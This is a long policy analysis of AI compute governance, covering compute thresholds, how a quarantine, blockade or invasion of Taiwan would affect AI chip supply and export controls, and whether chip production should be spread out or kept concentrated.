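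Revenue is easier to check than compute and does not change when algorithms improve. A rule that covered all general-purpose models from companies with more than $500 million in revenue would include a leading developer's smaller models. But it would miss a well-funded start-up with few customers, and last year's revenue is weak evidence of what a company is training now. It might also miss government projects, which could become more important in a war. New York's law, for instance, defines a "person" to include companies and other nongovernmental organisations, but not governments.

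Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does, but they come after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests cannot cover every danger and should not replace compute thresholds. The researchers propose using broad tests to decide when to lower a threshold. For example, if a new model matched last year's best scores with a fifth of the compute, regulators could cut the threshold to a fifth of its previous level.

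Lowering the threshold would work for a few years at most. At a tenfold annual improvement, a threshold that started at 10^26 would have to fall to 10^23 after three years, and 29 chips could reach that in 100 days. The threshold would then cover far more companies and universities than any regulator could supervise. A better arrangement would keep compute as a first filter, extend the duties of large developers to their smaller models, and use tests to find capable models from everybody else. The EU's 36 evaluators could not test every model, so developers or outside laboratories would have to do most of the testing.

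The EU can adapt fastest, because the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act without full parliamentary approval. California's bill originally let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and only the legislature can enact them. New York's first report with recommendations is due a year after California's first. By then, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations might take only a tenth of that compute.

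## What would a Taiwan crisis change?

A crisis over Taiwan is the most likely cause of a long halt in AI chip production. If production stopped for a year, the world would end that year with about 40 per cent of the AI compute it would otherwise have had, all of it in chips that owners already held. Export licensing would have little effect because there would be few new chips to export, and governments would depend on knowing where the existing chips were. A customs quarantine would probably leave the factories running, but it could weaken export controls more than an invasion would, because Washington might agree to lift the controls in exchange for an end to the quarantine.

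### The Strait in late 2026

Chinese military pressure on Taiwan was high but not exceptional in November 2026. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island, the most in any month of the year but 27 per cent fewer than in November 2025 (Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*). There were 49 flights on 2 November, about four a day in the week when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. The governing Democratic Progressive Party, which China distrusts, made large gains but did not unseat opposition incumbents in key cities (Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*).

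Taiwanese officials described a large, unannounced Chinese exercise across the western Pacific as "silent intimidation" before international meetings, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). But Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks several separate operations probably overlapped. Either way, large deployments are now so common that observers could mistake the start of a real blockade for another drill.

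Coast guard activity is more relevant to chips because coast guard ships would probably enforce a customs quarantine. In November they ran two law-enforcement patrols in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone, east of the island, and four times entered restricted waters around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island close to the Chinese coast. Connell counts 72 coast guard incursions so far in 2026.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

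| | Customs quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | China inspects some ships and aircraft | Almost nothing enters or leaves | Traffic stops around Taiwan and slows across the region |
| Power | Normal while fuel gets through | Falls over several weeks as fuel runs out | Attacks could cut it at once |
| Wafers | Production continues, with delays | Production stops when power or materials run out | Production probably stops within days |
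| Packaging | Continues, but China may hold finished chips | Stops, and finished chips stay on the island | Stops |
| Loss of world GDP in the first year | No separate estimate | 5.3% | 9.6% |

The GDP figures come from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which also describes how a quarantine might work. China would declare that its customs law applied around Taiwan and send the coast guard to inspect cargo, with the navy close by. Aircraft might have to disclose their cargo or land in China for inspection before going on to Taiwan.

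If inspectors applied the same rule to departing flights, Chinese officials could handle AI chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy. They could also let car chips through, for instance, while holding AI servers bound for the United States. China would then have something like its own export licensing system for the world's best chips, because even buyers that BIS allows would need Chinese customs officers to let their chips leave Taiwan.

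Bloomberg Economics considers a general rise in tensions the most likely of its five scenarios. This could include Chinese attempts to control traffic around Taiwan, but would cost the world only 0.2 per cent of GDP. A quarantine that held up most chip exports would cost much more, though probably less than a full blockade.

The most detailed public study of a blockade is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), which reports 26 war games run by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It sets the crisis in 2028. The games simulated 20 weeks, and the blockade ranged in severity from coast guard searches to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases, according to Defense News (2025).

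Cancian explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* that the researchers first calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. If Taiwan had moved further from coal and nuclear power and relied heavily on natural gas, electricity production would fall to 20 per cent of normal by week eight. If it had built up stocks and made other preparations, production would still be at 80 per cent. Defense News reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at 20 per cent.

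Even with enough electricity, chip plants would eventually run out of imported chemicals and gases, and they could not ship what they made. Preparation would therefore help the rest of the world mainly after the blockade, by letting the plants restart sooner. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories elsewhere to run out within weeks, and thinks exports could take months to resume if the plants had stood idle.

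CSIS's *Lights Out?* concludes that any blockade of Taiwan creates pressure to escalate that is difficult to contain. If China used its full military strength, Taiwan would need American forces to keep essential supplies arriving (Taiwan News). But the report's 26 war games were spread over many combinations of assumptions, so they cannot show how probable any outcome is.

Bloomberg Economics expects an invasion to involve a blockade, missile strikes, cyberattacks and possibly cut undersea cables. Even accurate missiles might damage chip plants, because many military targets are near industrial sites. Engineers might also refuse to work under fire. An earlier CSIS war game simulated an invasion in 2026, but most games covered only three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *#26*. That is enough time to study the landings but not the effects on industry.

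### The $10 trillion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of a war over Taiwan, $10 trillion, comes from a Bloomberg analysis of January 2024, which The Columbian republished. The February 2026 update puts the first-year cost at $10.6 trillion. The economists combined three kinds of damage:

- **Chips:** They estimated the shortage and cut production in industries that use chips by the same proportion, on the assumption that a car or phone missing one chip is unsaleable. In a war, production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75 per cent.
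- **Trade:** They assumed that trade between the United States and China stopped, that American allies and China imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on each other, and that ports across East Asia lost capacity. For each industry they counted only the larger of the chip and trade losses.
- **Markets:** They added a financial shock similar in size to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In this model, a war would reduce GDP in the first year by 11 per cent in China, 6.6 per cent in the United States, 14.7 per cent in Japan and 23 per cent in South Korea. Taiwan's loss of 40 per cent is an assumption based on other modern wars. A blockade would reduce GDP by 8.9 per cent in China and 3.2 per cent in the United States.

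The estimate could be too high because it assumes a war or blockade would last a year. Bloomberg Economics considers a few months plausible for a war and expects a blockade to end well within a year. The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and may understate a crash in AI shares. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15 per cent of world GDP.

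GDP is also a poor guide to AI compute. A car factory that runs out of chips has to stop, whereas a data centre can keep using the chips it already has.

### How much could the rest of the world produce?

Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity in 2024 at 62 per cent, while CNAS puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at roughly 90 per cent. The gap probably comes from different definitions of "advanced" and from the difference between capacity and output.

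Neither figure shows how many AI chips other countries could finish, because each chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging. If each is measured as a share of what normal production needs, then:

AI chip output = the smallest of the shares of logic, memory and packaging still available

Much of the memory would still come from South Korea if ships could reach it, and some logic dies would come from Arizona and Samsung. Packaging would be the main constraint. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, which Epoch AI's import data rely on. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not logic dies, already limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so other countries are unlikely to have much spare packaging capacity.

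Suppose the rest of the world could supply 38 per cent of the usual logic dies and 60 per cent of the memory, but could package only 5 per cent of the usual number of chips. Output would be 5 per cent of normal, and most of the dies would go into storage. The packaging figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable one for such an emergency. It would be surprising if output exceeded about a tenth of normal before the end of 2027, because companies would first have to equip new packaging lines and adapt chip designs to them.

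### Could China run captured plants?

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that China could not keep captured chip plants running. The United States and its allies could cut off the supplies the plants depend on, including ASML's lithography machines. Fighting might damage the plants, and an occupying government would struggle to keep skilled engineers. The analysis relies on sources from 2022 and earlier, but the dependence on ASML has not changed.

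Captured plants might still produce chips for a while from materials already on site, if the buildings, power supply and staff survived. Older production lines would probably keep running longest, because they do not need ASML's most advanced machines. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had made 7-nanometre chips without those machines by 2022, though slowly and in small numbers. Captured equipment and spare parts might therefore be more useful in SMIC's own plants than in TSMC's.

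Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States might go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind. That seems exaggerated, because China would probably struggle to run the plants. But even if China couldn't make any chips there, the United States would lose its main supply of AI chips.

### How much compute would a halt cost?

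Sales of new AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. When sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the total stock grows at the same rate. If today's stock is 1, it would normally reach 2.5 after a year, so new chips would add 1.5. If factories delivered only a fraction p of that planned output, the result would be:

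stock after one year = 1 + 1.5 × p

In one case in the table, a six-month blockade is followed by three months of restarting the plants, and output then returns to its planned level.

| Case | Stock after one year | Share of the stock expected without a crisis | Share of the stock less than a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Nine-month interruption | 1.5 | 60% | 34% |
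| A quarter of planned output | 1.4 | 55% | 27% |
| 5 per cent of planned output | 1.1 | 43% | 7% |
| Complete halt | 1.0 | 40% | 0% |

The nine-month case is optimistic, since output would probably not return to its planned level immediately. The growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, a complete halt would have a larger effect, leaving only a third of the expected stock. But You's figure for sales since 2024 is newer and implies slower growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that growth may have slowed further, though the evidence is not statistically significant.

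Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that these figures count delivered chips, including some not yet installed. Usable compute could therefore keep rising for a few months after deliveries stopped. The estimates do not subtract retired chips, which matters little during a boom but more during a halt. If 5 per cent of chips failed in a year and nobody could replace them, the stock would fall to 0.95 of its initial size.

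The loss from a halt would be even larger if compute is measured by how well chips run AI agents, which depends on memory and networking as well as speed. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity would otherwise have kept growing at that rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with about 22 per cent of the agent capacity it would have had.

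If production stopped for a year and then resumed at its previous level and growth rate, the stock would stay one year behind its original path, and so would remain at 40 per cent of the level expected without a crisis.

### Who would gain?

A halt would leave the United States far ahead of China. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

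But the United States would also lose far more new compute, since it received 78 per cent of it in the first half of 2026. Suppose the world's stock is 100 units, of which the United States has 72 and China 10, and a normal year would add 150 units. If the United States received 78 per cent of the new units and China 10 per cent, they would end the year with 189 and 25 units, and the American lead would grow from 62 units to 164. If no new compute were added, the lead would stay at 62.

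If Chinese factories could still add 3 units, the American advantage would shrink from about 7:1 to 5.5:1. But a war would hamper those factories by cutting off Taiwanese materials and packaging. Chinese companies would also lose smuggled chips and perhaps the data centres they rent abroad. China's starting position is uncertain too. ChinaTalk estimates its stock at 558,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending largely on how intensively companies use their chips.

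Within the industry, companies that already own chips would gain. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. AI developers that rent from them would have few alternatives, and a start-up without a long contract might be unable to get chips at any price.

### What would happen to the three instruments?

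Licensing would apply to much less of the world's compute. After a year of chip production at 5 per cent of planned output, new chips would make up 7 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 60 per cent in a normal year. Licensing officials would spend more of their time on used chips, including requests to move servers out of Japan, South Korea or Singapore before the fighting spread.

Tracking chips would become much more important, but it currently covers very little of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large data centres, including some still under construction, account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers about 100,000 chips, which is less than 1 per cent of that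 total even if each chip is as powerful as three H100s.

American officials could reach most of the other chips through domestic law, because the chips are in the United States. The hardest to track would be the 18 per cent, or about 8 million H100-equivalents, that went to neither the United States nor China. If 1 per cent of these went missing, the missing chips could complete nearly three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

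Compute thresholds would still apply, and the largest training runs might keep growing. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers. If chip production stopped, a developer using 10 per cent of the existing stock could quadruple its compute by taking over another 30 per cent from other users. Regulators should therefore not assume that the most capable models would stop growing if chip production stopped.

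The United States would also lose TSMC's help in enforcing the controls. American export rules apply to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because the plants use American technology, so the company has to check its customers and refuse prohibited orders. In 2024, these checks failed to keep a chip TSMC had made for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo out of a Huawei AI processor, but TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the chip was found.

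If the plants stopped, there would be no new orders to check. If China captured them, the new managers could accept orders from Huawei for as long as materials lasted. The United States could extend its export controls to the whole island, as Bloomberg Economics suggests it might if China took over Taiwan's chip industry. But it could no longer influence the plants' managers by threatening to cut off American equipment, because it would already have done so. Officials would have to enforce the rules through companies that supply parts and materials, and through the cloud companies that own finished chips.

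Governments could also lose records that help them track AI chips. TSMC and its packaging partners know how many AI chips they have finished and for which designers, and Taiwanese customs records help outsiders estimate where the chips went. If officials kept secure copies abroad, they could still compare chip designers' sales records with what the factories made. Keeping copies would cost little, but officials would have to make them before a crisis.

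### An embargo or a bargain?

A war would probably turn American export controls on China into a full embargo. Bloomberg Economics assumes that trade between the two countries would stop completely, and it is hard to imagine an American government licensing H200s for China during a war. An embargo would be simpler to administer than the current rules because officials would no longer have to judge whether a sale harmed American customers or whether a Chinese buyer was trustworthy.

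The controls also depend on other countries, whose support would be less certain. Japan and South Korea would have strong reasons to side with the United States, but they would also suffer some of the largest economic losses and might reserve scarce memory and materials for their own industries. Malaysia and Singapore host many AI chips and trade heavily with China, so they might try to stay neutral. A neutral government could refuse American inspectors without helping China in any other way. The United States could then know less about where chips were, even with a formally complete embargo.

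During a quarantine or blockade, China could instead offer to let ships through in return for weaker chip controls, and each week of shortages would make the offer more attractive. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 under pressure over rare earths, and losing Taiwan's chips would create far more pressure.

Washington also has reasons to refuse. During a blockade, relaxing the ban on selling the best chips to China would reward coercion and invite more of it, and Congress would probably object. A compromise might therefore begin with newer rules, such as the November 2026 restrictions on remote access.

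### Does dependence on chips deter an attack?

Taiwanese leaders sometimes call the chip industry a "silicon shield", because an attack would deprive both China and the United States of chips. Bloomberg's estimate that a blockade would cut China's GDP by 8.9 per cent, nearly three times the American loss, supports part of this argument. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published an argument that Taiwan could strengthen the shield by becoming indispensable to AI as well, since other countries would then have more reason to defend it.

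The chief objection is that China's leaders may care more about Taiwan than about what they would lose by attacking. Defense Priorities argues that they might accept enormous economic losses if they thought they would otherwise lose the chance of unification. The United States Institute of Peace's *Costly Conflict* likewise finds it unclear how much loss Xi would accept. The shield would therefore work best when China could easily postpone an attack, and worst when its leaders believed Taiwan was about to declare independence.

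Dependence can also cause trouble between Taiwan and the United States. The Lowy Institute warns that Taiwan's dominance in chips could lead to higher tariffs, and takes Washington's interest in supporting Intel as a sign that the United States does not want to rely on TSMC alone. The need for chips also does not settle whether the United States should fight. Defense Priorities argues that a war with China would do far more harm than losing the chips, and that an American military build-up might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

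Export controls weaken the shield in one respect. They stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for China, so China would lose less of its AI compute if the plants stopped. In the example above, the United States would lose nearly eight times as much new compute as China would. A Chinese government that cared mainly about the AI race could see that as a reason to halt production. But the wider economic losses would still fall more heavily on China, and they probably outweigh the incentive that the controls create.

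## Should chip production be spread out or kept concentrated?

A supply chain with few suppliers is easy to monitor but also easy to disrupt. The best compromise is probably a second complete production chain for AI chips, far from Taiwan and in a country that already enforces the export controls. Arizona is the obvious candidate, but the AI chips that TSMC fabricates there still go to Taiwan for packaging. China is building its own supply chain outside American licensing, though a shortage of memory chips keeps its output small.

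### The case for concentration

Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting or slowing AI development, in case they later decide it has become too dangerous. Under the proposed scheme, governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those data centres. Tracking is feasible because a few factories make almost all high-end AI chips. Barnett therefore calls this concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved", and expects new production to be much easier to track than chips already sold.

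Governments would preserve concentration through export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, they would allow exports only to countries likely to comply with a future verification scheme. Being an American ally would not be enough, since an ally might refuse to let foreign inspectors count its chips. The United States might also refuse, and any agreement with China would have to include American plants.

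Barnett rates the spread of production as difficult to reverse, which makes sense because few governments would close a plant that cost billions. But concentration is also hard to reverse quickly because new plants take years to build, so a government cannot wait until a crisis to start spreading production.

The case for concentration is strongest for a government that would welcome slower AI progress, because a halt in production would have some benefits for it. A government that uses licensing to keep its own companies ahead of China's has much more to lose from a halt, because it needs a steady supply of new chips.

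### The case for spreading production

CNAS notes that buyers had no alternative suppliers during the shortage. The United States and its allies already subsidise chip production, but without joint planning they may all invest in the same bottlenecks and neglect less visible inputs. CNAS wants Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and critical minerals, to coordinate this investment. Each country would build on its existing strengths, and the allies together would have no single point of failure.

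Those two aims conflict. If each country builds on its existing strengths, the Netherlands will keep making all the most advanced lithography machines and Taiwan will keep packaging most AI chips, so the whole chain would still stop if either country stopped production. To remove these weak points, some countries would have to pay to duplicate work that others do better.

The United States is helping to spread out chip production by subsidising TSMC's plants in Arizona. Verdict notes that TSMC and the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement in 2024, and the department later awarded the company up to $6.6 billion in direct funding. That is only about 2.5 per cent of the $265 billion that TSMC now plans to spend in Arizona, so subsidies can't be the main reason for the expansion. TSMC cites strong demand from American customers. Its plans include six fabs (plants that make wafers),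 two packaging plants and a research centre, and in July 2026 it announced several more fabs and packaging plants.

The table draws on GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and Orion's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*.

| Arizona site | Progress | Volume production |
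|---|---|---|
| First fab | Making 4-nanometre chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Building finished in 2025, equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | – |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | CoWoS packaging before 2029 |

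TSMC's first Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. It also makes AI chips, but cannot package them. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that TSMC had made some of the first GB300 chips there by July, but had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Foxconn and Wistron have server plants in Texas, so a chip made in Arizona may cross the Pacific twice before it goes into a server there.

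Other companies are trying to close this gap. In July Nvidia agreed to pay the packaging company Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand in the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). In September Amkor nearly tripled the planned clean-room space at its Arizona site, to 93,000 square metres, because customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle.

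Taiwan is expanding too. TSMC will add three packaging plants in Chiayi to the two already running, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. Taiwan also keeps the newest technology. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* explains that TSMC can legally make its 2-nanometre generation in the United States only once a newer process is running in Taiwan, which TSMC expects in 2028. TSMC has said Arizona will eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips.

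### How many AI chips can China make?

American licensing does not cover the AI chips that China designs and makes for itself. Huawei designs the best-known ones, the Ascend line, and SMIC makes the dies. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole line, according to Bloomberg reporting in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

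SMIC has enough factory space for this. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and export controls do not cover some of them.

But SMIC gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Chinese output would therefore respond slowly to a sudden shortage elsewhere.

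SMIC's newest process works for phone chips but not yet for data-centre chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) attributes this to low yields on large chips. If defects fall at random, a process that makes 60 per cent of phone chips correctly would make only about 5 per cent of chips six times as large correctly (0.6^6 ≈ 0.05). Real yields would be better, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip.

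Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip output. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 910C still uses HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, Huawei's plan for 2026 would need 4.8 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM and slower kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory makers should narrow the gap by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

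These small numbers would matter more if production in Taiwan stopped. Suppose Nvidia's output fell to 5 per cent of normal, while Huawei still made 4 per cent as much as Nvidia normally does. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined output would rise from about 4 per cent to 44 per cent. If Huawei could get only Chinese memory, its share would be about 17 per cent. A war would probably disrupt Huawei's production as well, but American licensing would still cover a much smaller share of the world's new chips than it does now.

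### Did export controls speed China up?

Chinese companies now dominate legal sales of AI chips in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company's share there has "dropped to zero". Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein of about 50 per cent for Huawei and 8 per cent for Nvidia. But Huawei's share can rise just because Nvidia sells fewer chips, even if Huawei makes no more. Legal sales figures also exclude smuggled chips.

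Critics argue that the export controls sped up China's chip industry by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) adds that such controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and that worldwide investment in AI hardware research seems to fit this pattern.

CNAS replies that Beijing was already spending billions on domestic chips, and that buying American chips would not keep Chinese companies dependent on them for long. China did set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Washington should keep its controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

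Both arguments are partly right. A ban on finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while controls on equipment and memory limit how many China can make. As long as Huawei is short of memory, extra customers can't increase its output much, though their money can pay for future factories. The critics would have a stronger case if Washington had restricted only finished chips.

Beijing's behaviour since then is harder to interpret. It discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, which suggests that it is willing to make sacrifices for independence even when American chips are available. But that willingness may be a result of years of export controls. Either way, selling China more chips now would probably not persuade it to close its own chip industry.

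The same reasoning exposes a weakness in Barnett's proposal. Withholding equipment from China slows its production, but it also pushes China to develop its own, which other governments could not withhold later. The proposal would still need China to let inspectors into its fabs.

### How many countries should make AI chips?

A middle position is to build more plants, but only in countries that accept the same rules. Experts from industry, universities and government reached a similar idea at a two-day European workshop in early 2025. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) calls it "strategic interdependence", a balance between local resilience and global cooperation. The participants worried that environmental damage would grow if every country pursued self-sufficiency, and fabs do use a great deal of energy and water. These experts described what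 they hoped for, but the workshop did not test whether it would work.

Suppose several countries each have a complete production chain and make equal shares of the world's AI chips. Assume also that, over ten years, each has a 5 per cent chance of a long halt in production and a separate 5 per cent chance of leaving the monitoring scheme.

| Producing countries | Chance that all production stops | Output lost if one country stops | Chance that at least one leaves monitoring |
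|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | Under 0.001% | 20% | 23% |

Adding a second producing country removes most of the risk of a complete halt. Adding more countries mainly reduces the damage when one of them stops producing, but it also keeps raising the chance that one will leave the monitoring scheme. The model assumes that halts in different countries are independent, but a war over Taiwan could also stop plants in South Korea and Japan. Adding one distant country is therefore worth more than adding several nearby ones.

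The average share of chips that escapes monitoring is 5 per cent in every row, because each country's departure matters less when more countries produce. That might be tolerable for export controls, but not for a strict ban on large training runs. At the growth rate in the Taiwan example, the world's stock of about 44 million H100-equivalents would normally grow by about 66 million in a year. A country that made 1 per cent of the new chips would have 660,000, enough to complete 22 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days.

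China already makes enough chips to defeat such a ban. If Huawei met its target of 600,000 chips and each did half as much useful work as an H100, the chips could complete ten of those runs at once. China's participation would matter far more to a strict ban than whether chips were made in two friendly countries or five.

Another fab in Arizona adds very little monitoring work under the present American controls, because the same company owns it and officials can inspect it under domestic law. A fab in a country that had never made advanced chips would make the controls depend on another government, whose cooperation could end. Amkor's plant falls in between, because officials would have to match the dies that leave TSMC with the chips that leave Amkor. They could also check the plant's output against its memory deliveries. A B300 has eight stacks of HBM, so a plant that had received 8 million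 stacks could not have made more than 1 million B300s.

Without packaging plants outside Taiwan, more fabs in Arizona would add almost nothing to the world's output during a halt in Taiwan. If Arizona's fabs and packaging plants could raise that output from 5 to 30 per cent of normal during a year-long halt, and memory still arrived from South Korea, the world would end the year with 58 per cent of the compute it would have had without the halt ((1 + 1.5 × 0.3) ÷ 2.5), instead of 43 per cent. Arizona is unlikely to have that capacity before the end of the decade. Until then, extra money for packaging would probably do more good than extra money for another fab.

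### Could governments stockpile chips instead?

A reserve of finished chips could be ready sooner than a new plant, but a useful one would be very expensive. Suppose the United States stored 5 per cent of a normal year's production, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is about 165,000 servers with eight B300s each. At the American price of April 2026, about $550,000 per server, they would cost roughly $90 billion. At the end of a complete one-year halt in chip production, the reserve would raise the world's compute from 40 to 43 per cent of its expected level.

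The chips would also lose value in storage. CNAS cites an estimate that computing performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, after one year in storage a chip would offer 77 per cent of the performance that the same money could then buy, falling to 59 per cent after two years and 46 per cent after three. A government would have to replace the reserve every few years to keep it up to date.

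In a shortage, however, old chips hold their value because buyers can't get new ones, as happened with H100 rental prices. CNAS reports that Meta planned to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get enough new servers. A reserve of three-year-old chips would therefore be useful if production stopped, even if it looked like a waste of money before then.

If governments bought chips during a shortage, companies that wanted to use them immediately would get fewer. If they bought during a glut, they would pay less and support manufacturers that might otherwise cut investment, as memory makers did in 2023 and 2024.

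Storing parts would be cheaper, but they are useful only to someone who can package them, and each generation of AI chip needs a particular type of memory. Stockpiled foreign HBM has helped Huawei keep making chips, which shows that stockpiling can work. For the same reason, a Western reserve of HBM would be an attractive target for smugglers.

A government could avoid leaving chips idle by paying cloud companies for priority access in an emergency. The companies would use the chips in normal times and give the government an agreed share during a crisis. This would cost less than stockpiling servers and would keep the hardware up to date, but it would only redistribute existing compute, so the companies' other customers would lose access when they had no alternative.

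Controlling a physical reserve would be a more serious governance problem. Barnett warns that states expecting a future ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored. Boxed chips can't respond to pings, and a rival would struggle to tell an emergency reserve from preparations for a secret training run. A government could reduce suspicion by declaring the reserve and letting inspectors count the chips once, seal them, and check the seals afterward.
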